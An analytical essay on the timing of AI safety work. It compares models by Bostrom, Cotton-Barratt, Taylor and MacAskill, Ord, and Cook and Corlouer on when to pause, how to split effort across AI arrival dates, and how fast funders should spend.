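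But the model assumes that the burst happens regardless of what researchers did beforehand. A two-year sequence of research fits into 3.6 months only if AI makes the research nearly seven times faster. If researchers had to spend the pause developing basic tests and theory, they might reduce the risk much more slowly. At 10% a year, they would cut it by only 3% in 3.6 months. A late pause may therefore be valuable largely because of earlier research.

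Amodei also thinks time is more valuable late than early. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he thinks the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because models then couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive people. He writes that studying their alignment risks felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. However, his own early work on learning from human preferences is a counterexample, since it carried over from much weaker systems to later ones.

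### Whose interests the model counts

Bostrom's advice on how long to wait depends on a person-affecting ethical view, which here means counting only the interests of people who are alive now. On that view, the main harm of delay is that about 170,000 people die every day while the world waits for better medicine.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

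(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Waiting can still be better than launching immediately, because safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at p and falls at a steady continuous rate r, the best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400). If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months.

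The fuller model uses the changing rates in the table, gives less weight to later years, and assumes that life after AGI is twice as good. If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause under the model is about nine months for an initial risk of 20%, and 1.3 years for an initial risk of 50%. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best choice under the model would be to skip the five years in both cases. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

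In *full speed ahead* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion, Jan Kulveit objects that even existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. For example, they want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Another commenter points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Under the simple model, a launch would also be justified if it killed 97% of people and gave each survivor 1,400 years.

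Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more complex view and so worth working out. He also agreed that people might quote the paper loosely in support of acceleration. He had planned an analysis based on minimising existential risk, but left it for future work.

The recommended pauses therefore don't apply to existential risk. Someone who gives full weight to future generations should keep waiting as long as the yearly fall in AI risk is larger than the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe. If the other risks come to 0.1% a year, and AI risk starts at 10% and falls by 2% of its current level each year, the best launch date is about 37 years after the fall begins, when AI risk is just under 5%. The comparison between early and late months still applies, because it depends only on how quickly safety work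 reduces the risk.

Even so, a delay can backfire. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

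### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, revealed the delay on 30 November 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei adds that no incident prompted the decision, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

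The AI Futures Project expects the delay to have little effect on the deadline, because Anthropic's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. All of these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the risk.

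Six weeks can still help with security, which has to be in place before there are any model weights to steal. The timing looks worse for alignment. If the next model were the AGI in Bostrom's model, six weeks of safety work before it existed would cut the risk by about 1%, while six weeks just afterwards would cut it by 13%. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could matter more than the delay, but if Brooks is right, the transferred researchers will at first take up the existing safety researchers' time.

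Lifland and his colleagues believe that making the risk very small would require slowing AI development for many years, even if AI helps with the safety research. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, the fastest safety gains are over within 1.3 years of AGI. Bostrom and Lifland's group disagree partly about ethics and partly about how much of the necessary research people can do in a short time.

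Even a short, late pause needs early preparation. In another version of his model, Bostrom lets developers test the system repeatedly and use the results to decide whether to launch it. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Somebody has to design those tests, and the people in charge have to be willing to act on them. If a government is to enforce the pause, it also needs legal power, and passing a law like the EU AI Act takes years.

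## Dividing effort between early and late arrival of advanced AI

A campaign for a law that takes four years to pass achieves nothing if transformative AI arrives in two, and an emergency plan for today's models may be useless if transformative AI arrives in twenty. People working on AI risk therefore have to decide how much effort to put into preparing for early arrival and how much for late. A simple rule is to divide the work in proportion to the probabilities, so that if late arrival is four times as likely as early arrival, four fifths of the work goes into preparing for it.

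Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that, other things being equal, this rule assigns too little effort to early arrival because it doesn't account for what other people will do. If AI arrives late, many more people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's contribution matters less. His model of the direct value of work formalizes this argument, but his model in which work attracts more work gives the opposite answer.

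### What one more year of research is worth

Both models depend on how the chance of success rises with the amount of work. Cotton-Barratt had studied this in an earlier essay on problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumes that people solve a problem once they have put in D units of work, and not before. Suppose D lies somewhere between a and b, and is as likely to fall between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 10,000 and 20,000. The chance that x units of work are enough is then

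P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

and the value of one more unit is the slope of this curve:

1 / [x × ln(b/a)]

For example, suppose alignment might take anything from 1,000 to 1 million researcher-years. Each doubling of the total work done before the deadline then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra researcher-year adds about 0.0014 percentage points if the total is 10,000, and a tenth of that if the total is 100,000. Its value is inversely proportional to the total, which includes work by people who haven't joined the field yet.

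The formula fails when people know more about the difficulty. If alignment is certain to take at least 10,000 researcher-years, and early arrival leaves time for only 8,000, an extra researcher-year spent on early arrival achieves nothing. Someone that pessimistic about early arrival should prepare for late arrival, when success is at least possible.

### The direct value of work

Cotton-Barratt calls the early problem S (for "soon"). It means that people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years of 2015. The late problem, L, means that this happens 20 to 70 years after 2015. He leaves out even later dates because current work probably matters less for them. For each problem he defines three quantities:

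- p is the probability that people will face the problem.
- n is the relevance of work done now, which nearsightedness reduces.
- r is the total amount of relevant work that people will do on the problem before they need a solution.

An extra unit of work now is worth p × n / r, so the value of work on S relative to work on L is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

This treats the two problems as equally uncertain in difficulty. Cotton-Barratt thinks correcting for this would rarely change the answer much. Even if one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the ratio would change by a factor of two.

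He then collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The table also includes h, the amount of work people had already done on each problem, which the growth model uses.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | Eight estimates, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
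| Past work, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the ratio is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work on early arrival is worth about three times as much as one on late arrival, even though late arrival is more than four times as likely.

The break-even probability ratio is 1/(1.5 × 10), or about 0.07. If AI is certain to arrive within the 70 years, that ratio means a 6% chance that it arrives in the first 20, and the researchers' median ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance.

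The result depends most on r(L)/r(S), and the median of 10 looks modest. Suppose AI arrives after 10 years in the early case and after 45 in the late case, the midpoints of the two periods. If people did the same amount of work every year, the ratio would be 4.5. If the amount grew by 4% a year, the ratio would be about 10, and at 20% a year it would be about 700. The safety field has grown by about 20% a year since 2010, though it is unlikely to keep up that rate for 45 years. The researchers may therefore have underestimated how crowded the field would be in the late case.

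Uncertainty about the total also matters, because the model uses the average of 1/r, not one divided by the average of r. If a problem has an even chance of receiving 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years, the average total is 5,500. But an extra year is worth as much as it would be with a known total of about 1,800, because it does much more good if the total is small. This uncertainty is probably larger for late arrival, so it narrows the gap somewhat.

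### When work attracts more work

The direct-value model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubts this, so his growth model assumes a strong effect. In this model, people have already done h units of work on a problem, and the total grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. Adding one unit today raises the total by a fraction 1/h, and it stays higher by the same fraction until the deadline.

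Since the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total, a 1% increase is worth the same whether the total is a thousand units or a million. The date of the deadline therefore drops out, and so does r. Cotton-Barratt also leaves out n. The ratio becomes

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

With the medians, this is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is worth about one and a half times as much as work on early arrival. The break-even probability ratio is 1/3, or about 0.33, which corresponds to a 25% chance that AI arrives in the first 20 years. The researchers' median of 0.22 falls between the two break-even points, so the two models give different answers.

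The models disagree mainly because they treat future workers differently. In the direct-value model, the many people who join the field before a late deadline make today's work less important, whereas in the growth model today's work helps to recruit them. Cotton-Barratt considers the growth model's assumptions unrealistic, since growth may level off or be caused by outside events, and he notes that these assumptions favour late arrival.

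He expects the truth to lie between the models, but averaging 3.3 and 0.66 would be a mistake. Attracting other people's work can do far more good than the original work does directly, so growth deserves more weight when it happens at all. Suppose, for example, that total work on early arrival will eventually be ten times the work already done on it, that today's work on early arrival is fully relevant, and that everything else takes its median value. Work on late arrival is then more valuable if a 1% increase in past work raises the final total by as little as 0.14%. That figure depends on the invented factor of ten, but it shows that even fairly weak growth effects can reverse the result of the direct-value model.

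The result varies even more with the estimates than with the choice of model. The direct-value model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest, while the growth model ranges from 0.17 to 17. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that switching from one researcher's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

His more cautious conclusion, that neither problem is several orders of magnitude more important than the other, holds up better than either number. An unusually good opportunity to prepare for one date will therefore often be better than a typical opportunity to prepare for the other. He also thought the models weakly supported paying more attention to early arrival than people did in 2015.

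### How this changes Ord's advice

Ord recommended a decade of mostly meta-level work, followed by more object-level research. He allowed for some early research, but valued it for how it helped later work. This advice doesn't cover early arrival. If AI arrives in five years, there won't be time for better-informed people to do the research later, so early research has to be valuable for its own results.

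Only people alive now can prepare for AI that arrives in 2030, while many more people, including some not yet born, will be able to prepare for AI that arrives in 2060. Work done now is therefore a much larger share of the total for the early date, so with diminishing returns, each hour spent preparing for that date can do more good. Cotton-Barratt thought this might outweigh the advantage of meta-level work. He also pointed out that a catastrophe or some other unforeseen event can ruin a long-term investment before it produces any benefit.

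For late arrival, his models support Ord's view. They suggest that work on late arrival is useful now mainly because it attracts attention and more work, so people should design it to do that. Together, the two views imply doing some object-level research for early arrival while doing mostly meta-level work for late arrival.

Someone preparing for early arrival would also do different research. They might assume that AI will take a particular form and try to solve the problem for that form, because there wouldn't be time to find a more general solution. Christiano's work on prosaic AGI is an example.

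In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought people would probably neglect preparing for early arrival because they hate to look silly. Suppose someone correctly gives early arrival a 1% chance and spends 20 years preparing for it. In most of the other 99% of cases, it will seem obvious afterwards that AI was never going to arrive so soon, and the 20 years will look wasted. He thought people's preference for close, concrete problems would push the other way, but less strongly.

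He also worried that a large effort focused on early arrival could make the field look foolish if AI didn't arrive early, and so make it harder to get attention for late arrival. Ord now expects some of this to happen in 2027, because many media outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

### Automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045

In January 2026 Mia Taylor and William MacAskill took up the question again in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that also appeared as *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*. They leave probability aside and compare leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given time. They consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development:

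| Full automation by the end of | Likely leader | Situation of the AI safety field | Work that becomes more valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A current American front-runner | Plenty of money, but no time to spend most of it well | Detailed plans based on techniques that already exist |
| 2035 | Probably the United States, with a substantial chance of China | Institutions have had a decade to get used to AI | Outreach to students; support for politicians in junior offices |
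| 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | Much better understanding, but perhaps few good ways to spend money | The same long-term projects; building a safety field in China |

Taylor and MacAskill also expect AI to advance more slowly after automation if automation comes later. Institutions would then have more warning of problems and more time to use human-level AI to solve them.

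People who argue for preparing for early arrival usually say that the risk of AI takeover is higher and that fewer people are working on it. Forethought accepts both points but adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover, and let K be the value of the future if people avoid one. K runs from 0, the value of a future after a takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. The expected value is P × K, so people can improve it in two ways:

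- Raising P by ΔP adds ΔP × K. Taylor and MacAskill call this takeover impact.
- Raising K by ΔK adds P × ΔK. They call this trajectory impact.

Alignment research mostly raises P. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power raises K, but it can also reduce existential risk as defined here, because a permanent dictatorship would drastically reduce humanity's potential.

### Estimating the value of a future without takeover

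Taylor and MacAskill each estimated K for the three dates by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that there is no AI takeover and that the outcomes in the rows above it have gone well. The version of the note Forethought posted for online discussion gives the figures in full:

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
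| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or compromise | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, K | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

"Extreme concentration of power" means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. "Good enough values" are values that would lead people who reflected on them well to a near-best future. The last probability covers failures such as locking in values too soon or being unable to strike bargains between people who want different things.

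On Taylor's estimates, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much (0.27/0.21) if automation comes in 2035 instead of 2027. On MacAskill's estimates, the ratio is 1.54. For 2035 compared with 2045, the note gives a ratio of 1.93 on Taylor's figures, but it uses 0.14 as the product of her four probabilities for 2045. The product is 0.16, which would make the ratio about 1.75. MacAskill's ratio for the same comparison is 1.58.

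Taylor's figures for concentration of power combine the risks from the United States and China. She puts the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage over everyone else at 85% if advanced AI arrives in 2027 and 55% if it arrives in 2035. If the United States does gain that advantage, she puts the chance of a coup that concentrates power at 22% for 2027 and 10% for 2035. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10% for 2027 and 30% for 2035, with about a 50% chance that extreme concentration of power follows. The total risk is therefore about 24% for 2027 and 20% for 2035. Later arrival lowers the risk from an American coup by 13 percentage points but raises the risk from Chinese dominance by 10.

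These steps affect the result less than the two rows below them, on values and reflection. If those two rows were the same for 2027 and 2035, the ratio would fall from 1.29 to 1.04 on Taylor's estimates and from 1.54 to 1.06 on MacAskill's. Those rows also have the weakest support. Taylor calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last one.

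Taylor and MacAskill warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, "could easily lead us to switch" to favouring 2027. They consider the numbers less important than the general point that people should take K into account. They are right, because a ratio of 1.3 or 1.5 is small compared with the disagreements about probability and is not a good reason to choose a career.

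### Different advice for researchers and funders

People who want to reduce the risk of takeover can use these estimates to compare preparing for automation in 2027 with preparing for it in 2035. If a researcher could lower the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case, preparing for 2027 has higher leverage only if she could lower it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. This threshold doesn't account for how likely each date is. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, she needs a reduction of about 2.6 to 3.1 points in the 2027 case.

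Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well can pass the leverage test, because they can start at once and skilled people would be scarce. Funders are less likely to pass it, because new organisations need time to hire and train people, which makes it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. The note therefore advises funders to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035.

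Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people trying to raise K prepare for advanced AI arriving in 2045. They expect a takeover to be easier to avoid if AI arrives later, because there will be more safety research and institutions will have more time to react. If the chance of avoiding one were 60% for 2027 and 80% for 2045, for example, the same improvement in K would be worth a third more in 2045. They don't know whether people could improve K by as much by then, since the safety field may have less influence.

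They also give reasons why takeover could instead be less likely with early arrival. The strongest is that today's AI may be unusually safe, because language models learn a great deal about human values from human text and a later kind of AI might not. If this is right, both the advice to work on K for 2045 and the claim that early arrival is riskier would be weaker.

The advice is also dated. In January, the end of 2027 was almost two years away, and a researcher could have started a two-year project for the early date. Only 13 months now remain, which is too little time to complete one.

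### Hedging against early arrival or betting on it

Ord thinks the world as a whole prepares too little for early arrival. He wants governments, civil society and academics to hedge against it, which means giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies, because it would come when people are least prepared. He thinks specialists in AI risk already do this, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything specialists are working on, but he sees far more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones.

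The logarithmic model can be used to estimate how much effort a community should put into early arrival as a hedge. Suppose early arrival has a 30% chance and late arrival a 70% chance. Other people will do 500 researcher-years of work for early arrival and 2,000 for late arrival, and the community has 1,000 more to allocate. Leaving aside relevance and growth, the best division makes the total for each date proportional to its probability, so the community should put 550 researcher-years into early arrival and 450 into late arrival. Giving early arrival 55% of the community's effort is a sensible hedge even though its probability is only 30%, but if the community gave it 90%, moving some of that effort to late arrival would do more good.

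For the same reason, Cotton-Barratt's figure of 3.3 applies only to one extra unit of work in 2015. If people responded by increasing the total work on early arrival 3.3-fold, while the total for late arrival stayed the same, the advantage would disappear.

Ord's other inputs have changed too. His current forecast gives a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2038 and about a 40% chance that it arrives between then and 2126, a ratio of 1.25. With that ratio and the other 2015 medians, even the growth model favours early arrival, by 3.75 to 1. But those medians include an estimate that people had done three times as much work on late arrival as on early arrival. Most safety research now concerns language models, so the imbalance may have reversed. If people have done three times as much work on early arrival, the growth model gives a ratio of 0.42 and favours late arrival again.

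Ord argues for preparing for late arrival partly because the world could be very different by then. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, other companies may lead the industry, China may make its own advanced chips, and mass unemployment may have made voters much more supportive of regulation. He therefore advises people to be less attached to plans that depend on today's companies and politicians, and less willing to compromise their principles to please them. In his interview with Wiblin, he gives the example of building a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless with only two years left but could be the most important project of all with ten.

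### Replies to Ord

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagrees with the emphasis on late arrival, arguing in the comments on Ord's essay that most people, or at least most labour weighted by quality, should focus on short timelines. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance that it will within five.

Greenblatt also thinks work for early arrival has more leverage. Less will have changed by then, so people can aim their work better. The risk is higher, which he thinks gives most projects more room to help. People also tend to think more clearly about concrete, nearby problems. Taylor and MacAskill's argument applies to the second reason, because a riskier world has more risk to remove but may also have a less valuable future to protect. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that people should put much of their effort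 into making the future better, and that this work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He disagrees with both parts but says he is very uncertain.

His most important claim may be that work for early arrival usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work for late arrival is less useful if AI arrives early. Cotton-Barratt models the two as separate. Even in the growth model, where early work is worth only 0.66 times as much as late work, early work is the better choice if it keeps just over a third of its value for late arrival and late work has no value for early arrival. A safety test for current AI models might well keep that much value, but a campaign that depends on good relations with one administration probably wouldn't.

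Forethought partly agrees, because research that prepares for early arrival also builds a community that can work on other problems later. But some long-term projects would suffer if people postponed them, and preparing for early arrival can also do harm if AI arrives late. Another reader replied to Greenblatt that AI companies use the same urgency to justify building the most advanced systems themselves.

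Another commenter on Ord's essay doubts that specialists hedge well against early arrival. The commenter thinks specialists put too much effort into solving alignment and too little into delaying AI, even though alignment is less likely to be solved the sooner AI arrives. Research on AI problems other than alignment tends to have the same fault, because it almost never explains how to solve those problems on a short timeline. The commenter thinks the best answer on a short timeline is to pause AI.

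Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model supports the commenter on delay, at least if delay has no other downsides. On the median estimate, ten times as much relevant work gets done before a late arrival as before an early one. If the difficulty of the problem spans three factors of ten, that raises the chance of solving it by 33 percentage points. Using the 2015 odds, moving 1 percentage point of probability from early to late arrival would then do as much good as a 14% increase in all the work for early arrival. The model doesn't cover whether a campaign could achieve such a delay with fewer resources than researchers would need to add 14% to their work.

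A reader of Taylor and MacAskill's note took the opposite view from Greenblatt, suggesting that the community gives too little priority to medium and long timelines, perhaps because of social biases. So specialists disagree even about which timelines their field neglects. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each timeline. That would help to settle the dispute between Ord and his critics, because it is hard to tell from a few projects whether the community is hedging across timelines or betting on one.

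### Dividing the work between people

A community can prepare for several possible arrival dates of advanced AI without each member preparing for all of them. *The practical value of flawed models* argues that hedging is difficult for someone who works on AI governance. If advanced AI is a few years away, that person might join a state government or seek allies in the current administration. If it is 30 years away, building expertise in industry or a federal institution might be better. Someone who tries to do both risks doing poorly in either case.

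Specialising avoids much of this loss. Suppose a specialist achieves one unit of good if AI arrives on the date they prepared for and nothing otherwise, while someone who prepares for both dates achieves 0.3 units on either date. Two specialists who prepare for different dates then achieve one unit between them whichever date is right, compared with 0.6 for two people who both hedge.

Ord recommends this kind of specialisation in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the write-up of his interview with Wiblin. He agrees that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejects the advice that everyone should choose projects with quick results. If a five-year project would do ten times as much good as a quick one, it is still the better choice even after the chance of early arrival halves its expected value.

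Ord thinks fear of regret distorts these decisions. Someone who spends four years building an institution, only for AI to make it irrelevant, will feel foolish, but the decision may still have been right given what anyone knew at the time. Cotton-Barratt described the same fear in 2015 and expected it to discourage people from preparing for early arrival. Now that many specialists expect advanced AI soon, the fear can also discourage people from preparing for late arrival.

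People choosing between work for early and late arrival should give their own position more weight than small differences in leverage. A researcher who can test next year's models at an AI company should probably do that, while a civil servant with a good chance of running a department in ten years shouldn't resign because advanced AI might arrive in three. Funders and career advisers have a different job because they can see more of the field than any one worker can. If every applicant they meet is preparing for AI to arrive in 2028, they should give extra weight to the next good proposal that prepares for 2040, even if its author would be slightly more useful on a project for 2028.

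## When to spend money on AI safety

A funder can save money instead of choosing today between a project for 2028 and a project for 2040. A researcher who takes this year off can't work the lost hours in 2030, but a foundation that saves $1 million can spend it then, along with any returns. At 8.5% a year, roughly the historical return on large American shares, the $1 million would grow to about $2.7 million by 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI. Saving is also a good response to nearsightedness, because the foundation could spend the money on a danger that nobody had thought of in 2026.

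But money helps only once it pays for work, and AI may arrive before then. By the earlier formula for growth against an unknown deadline, saving at 8.5% a year breaks even with spending now if AI has a 7.8% chance of arriving each year. That favours saving under Ord's forecast and spending under Kokotajlo's older one.

The formula leaves out diminishing returns, which give a funder a reason to spread its spending over many years.

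### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer combined these considerations in October 2022. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can buy research, buy influence over how AI develops, or save. With their central guesses filled in, capital (M), research (R) and influence (I) change over time like this:

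dM/dt = r × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

dI/dt = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Here x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence, in millions of dollars. Capital grows at a rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The factor c shrinks as more groups compete for influence. The last terms in the second and third equations are the yearly losses of old research and old influence, respectively. The term I^0.3 makes further influence cheaper for a funder who already has some, for instance because people trust a funder with a good reputation.

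Because the exponents on spending are small, returns diminish quickly within a year. A funder who spends $240 million on research in a year gets 5.2 units of it, and one who spends $480 million gets only 6.4. Splitting a fixed sum evenly over two years buys 62% more research than spending it all in one, so saving everything for a final push is a poor plan for research, as it is for influence. The decay terms, however, favour buying later.

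The next step combines the two stocks into a single number, preparedness:

S = [γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight γ reflects how important research is compared with influence, and ρ reflects how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, a funder can make up for having no influence by doing more research. If ρ is very negative, whichever is scarcer limits preparedness, so a brilliant safety technique is of little use when no developer will adopt it. Cook and Corlouer chose 0.3 because they consider the problem mainly technical but don't think anyone can solve it without influencing developers.

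Preparedness then determines the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S0)))

The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. S0 is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. Extra preparedness helps a lot in the middle of the curve and little at either end.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the last step averages over AI timelines:

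U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

For each date, the formula multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then, p(t), by the chance of success at that date, and adds up the results to get U. The discount rate d is 2% a year. It accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless, and makes a success in 2100 count 21% as much as one in 2022. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest U. The search can miss the true maximum, so a better schedule may exist.

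### How much to spend, as of 2022

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three levels of difficulty and three median dates for AGI. The table shows the best average yearly spending for 2022 to 2030 as a share of the funder's capital. The figure in brackets is the gain in U compared with spending a constant 4% a year, split equally between research and influence.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
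|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 10% | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 4% | 35% (12.3%) | 6–8% (5.9%) | 5–9% (1.6%) |

The bottom row has ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places. They also put the gain in the central case at around 30% in their discussion, twice the figure in their table.

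They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% of its AI money a year, so every cell implied that it should spend faster. The gains are relative. With their central inputs, U is about 0.32, so a 15% gain is roughly four percentage points of discounted chance of success, which would be a large improvement from changing a budget.

A harder problem calls for more spending if AGI is near and less if it is far away. The likely reason is the S-shaped curve relating preparedness to the chance of success. In the hard case, an extra unit of preparedness adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success at the start of the curve and 1.25 points halfway up, more than six times as much. In the easy case, it adds 3.75 points at the start and 5 points halfway up, so moving up the curve increases the return by a much smaller proportion.

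A funder facing a hard problem and a distant deadline can invest its money and spend heavily later, so that the research and influence it buys are still current at the deadline. If the deadline is close, the funder should spend heavily at once, because it has no time to let its money grow and a modest budget would barely raise the chance of success. Cook and Corlouer add that steadier spending is better if no schedule would get the funder to the point where more research and influence sharply raise that chance.

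Cook and Corlouer also tested what would happen if a warning, which they call a fire alarm, came shortly before AGI. With six months' warning and a tenth of its money available to spend in that time, the funder gets 36% more utility than with no warning. With a year's warning and a fifth of its money, it gets 56% more. In the best schedule, the funder also spends faster before the warning than it would if none were coming. They conclude that people should work on recognising when AGI is close and plan what they would do next.

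### Problems with the estimates

A user of the model has to supply around 40 parameters, and most of the defaults are quick guesses. Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness to be that it doesn't explicitly include research that other people pay for. This hardly matters if outsiders do little research, but if they do a lot, the timing of the funder's own spending makes little difference. By 2026 most safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences came from outside the original community, so the omission looks worse now than it did then.

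The funder's actions also don't affect when AGI arrives in the model, so it can't be used to value a campaign to delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer doubted, however, that funders could delay an early arrival by much. The model also leaves out any improvement in AI's ability to help with the research as AGI approaches, though users can imitate this by adjusting other inputs.

Cook and Corlouer's largest error was in their estimate of the money available. They counted $32.3 billion of wealth in effective altruism and assumed that at least $4 billion of it was for AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, accounted for $17 billion of the total, and he lost his fortune within weeks of publication. In the paper's sensitivity test, a funder who starts with half the money gets 31% less utility.

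Cook and Corlouer assumed that capital was growing at 20% a year because the community's wealth had risen from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022, including Bankman-Fried's money. Without his money, it rose to $15.3 billion, or about 6% a year. Slower growth and less capital both lower the best rate of spending in the model, though Cook and Corlouer found that even with 5% growth, the best rate was higher than the community's actual rate.

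A deeper problem with the 20% is that much of the growth came from new donors, whose arrival doesn't raise the return on money already saved. An existing funder who expects new donors has less reason to save, because the later years will be well funded anyway. Cook and Corlouer knew their model left out the arrival of new donors, but some preliminary tests made them doubt that including it would change much.

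On 29 November 2022, after FTX had collapsed, Cook added a version that draws nearly every parameter at random and allows the funder's capital to fall. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, it was best to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These results use few samples, but they are a better guide than the headline range of 5% to 35%, because a real funder doesn't know which of the table's assumptions are true. They are still higher than the old rate of 3%, but not by enough to make it look reckless.

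A reader who had studied the same question also objected that choosing a schedule for all the money is the wrong problem for a funder who controls only part of it. He argued that such a funder has to consider how other donors will respond, because they may give less when it gives more. Cook replied that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe share a goal, so treating them as one actor works well enough. That was a fair reply when a couple of donors held most of the money, but it is weaker now that thousands of AI company employees may become donors.

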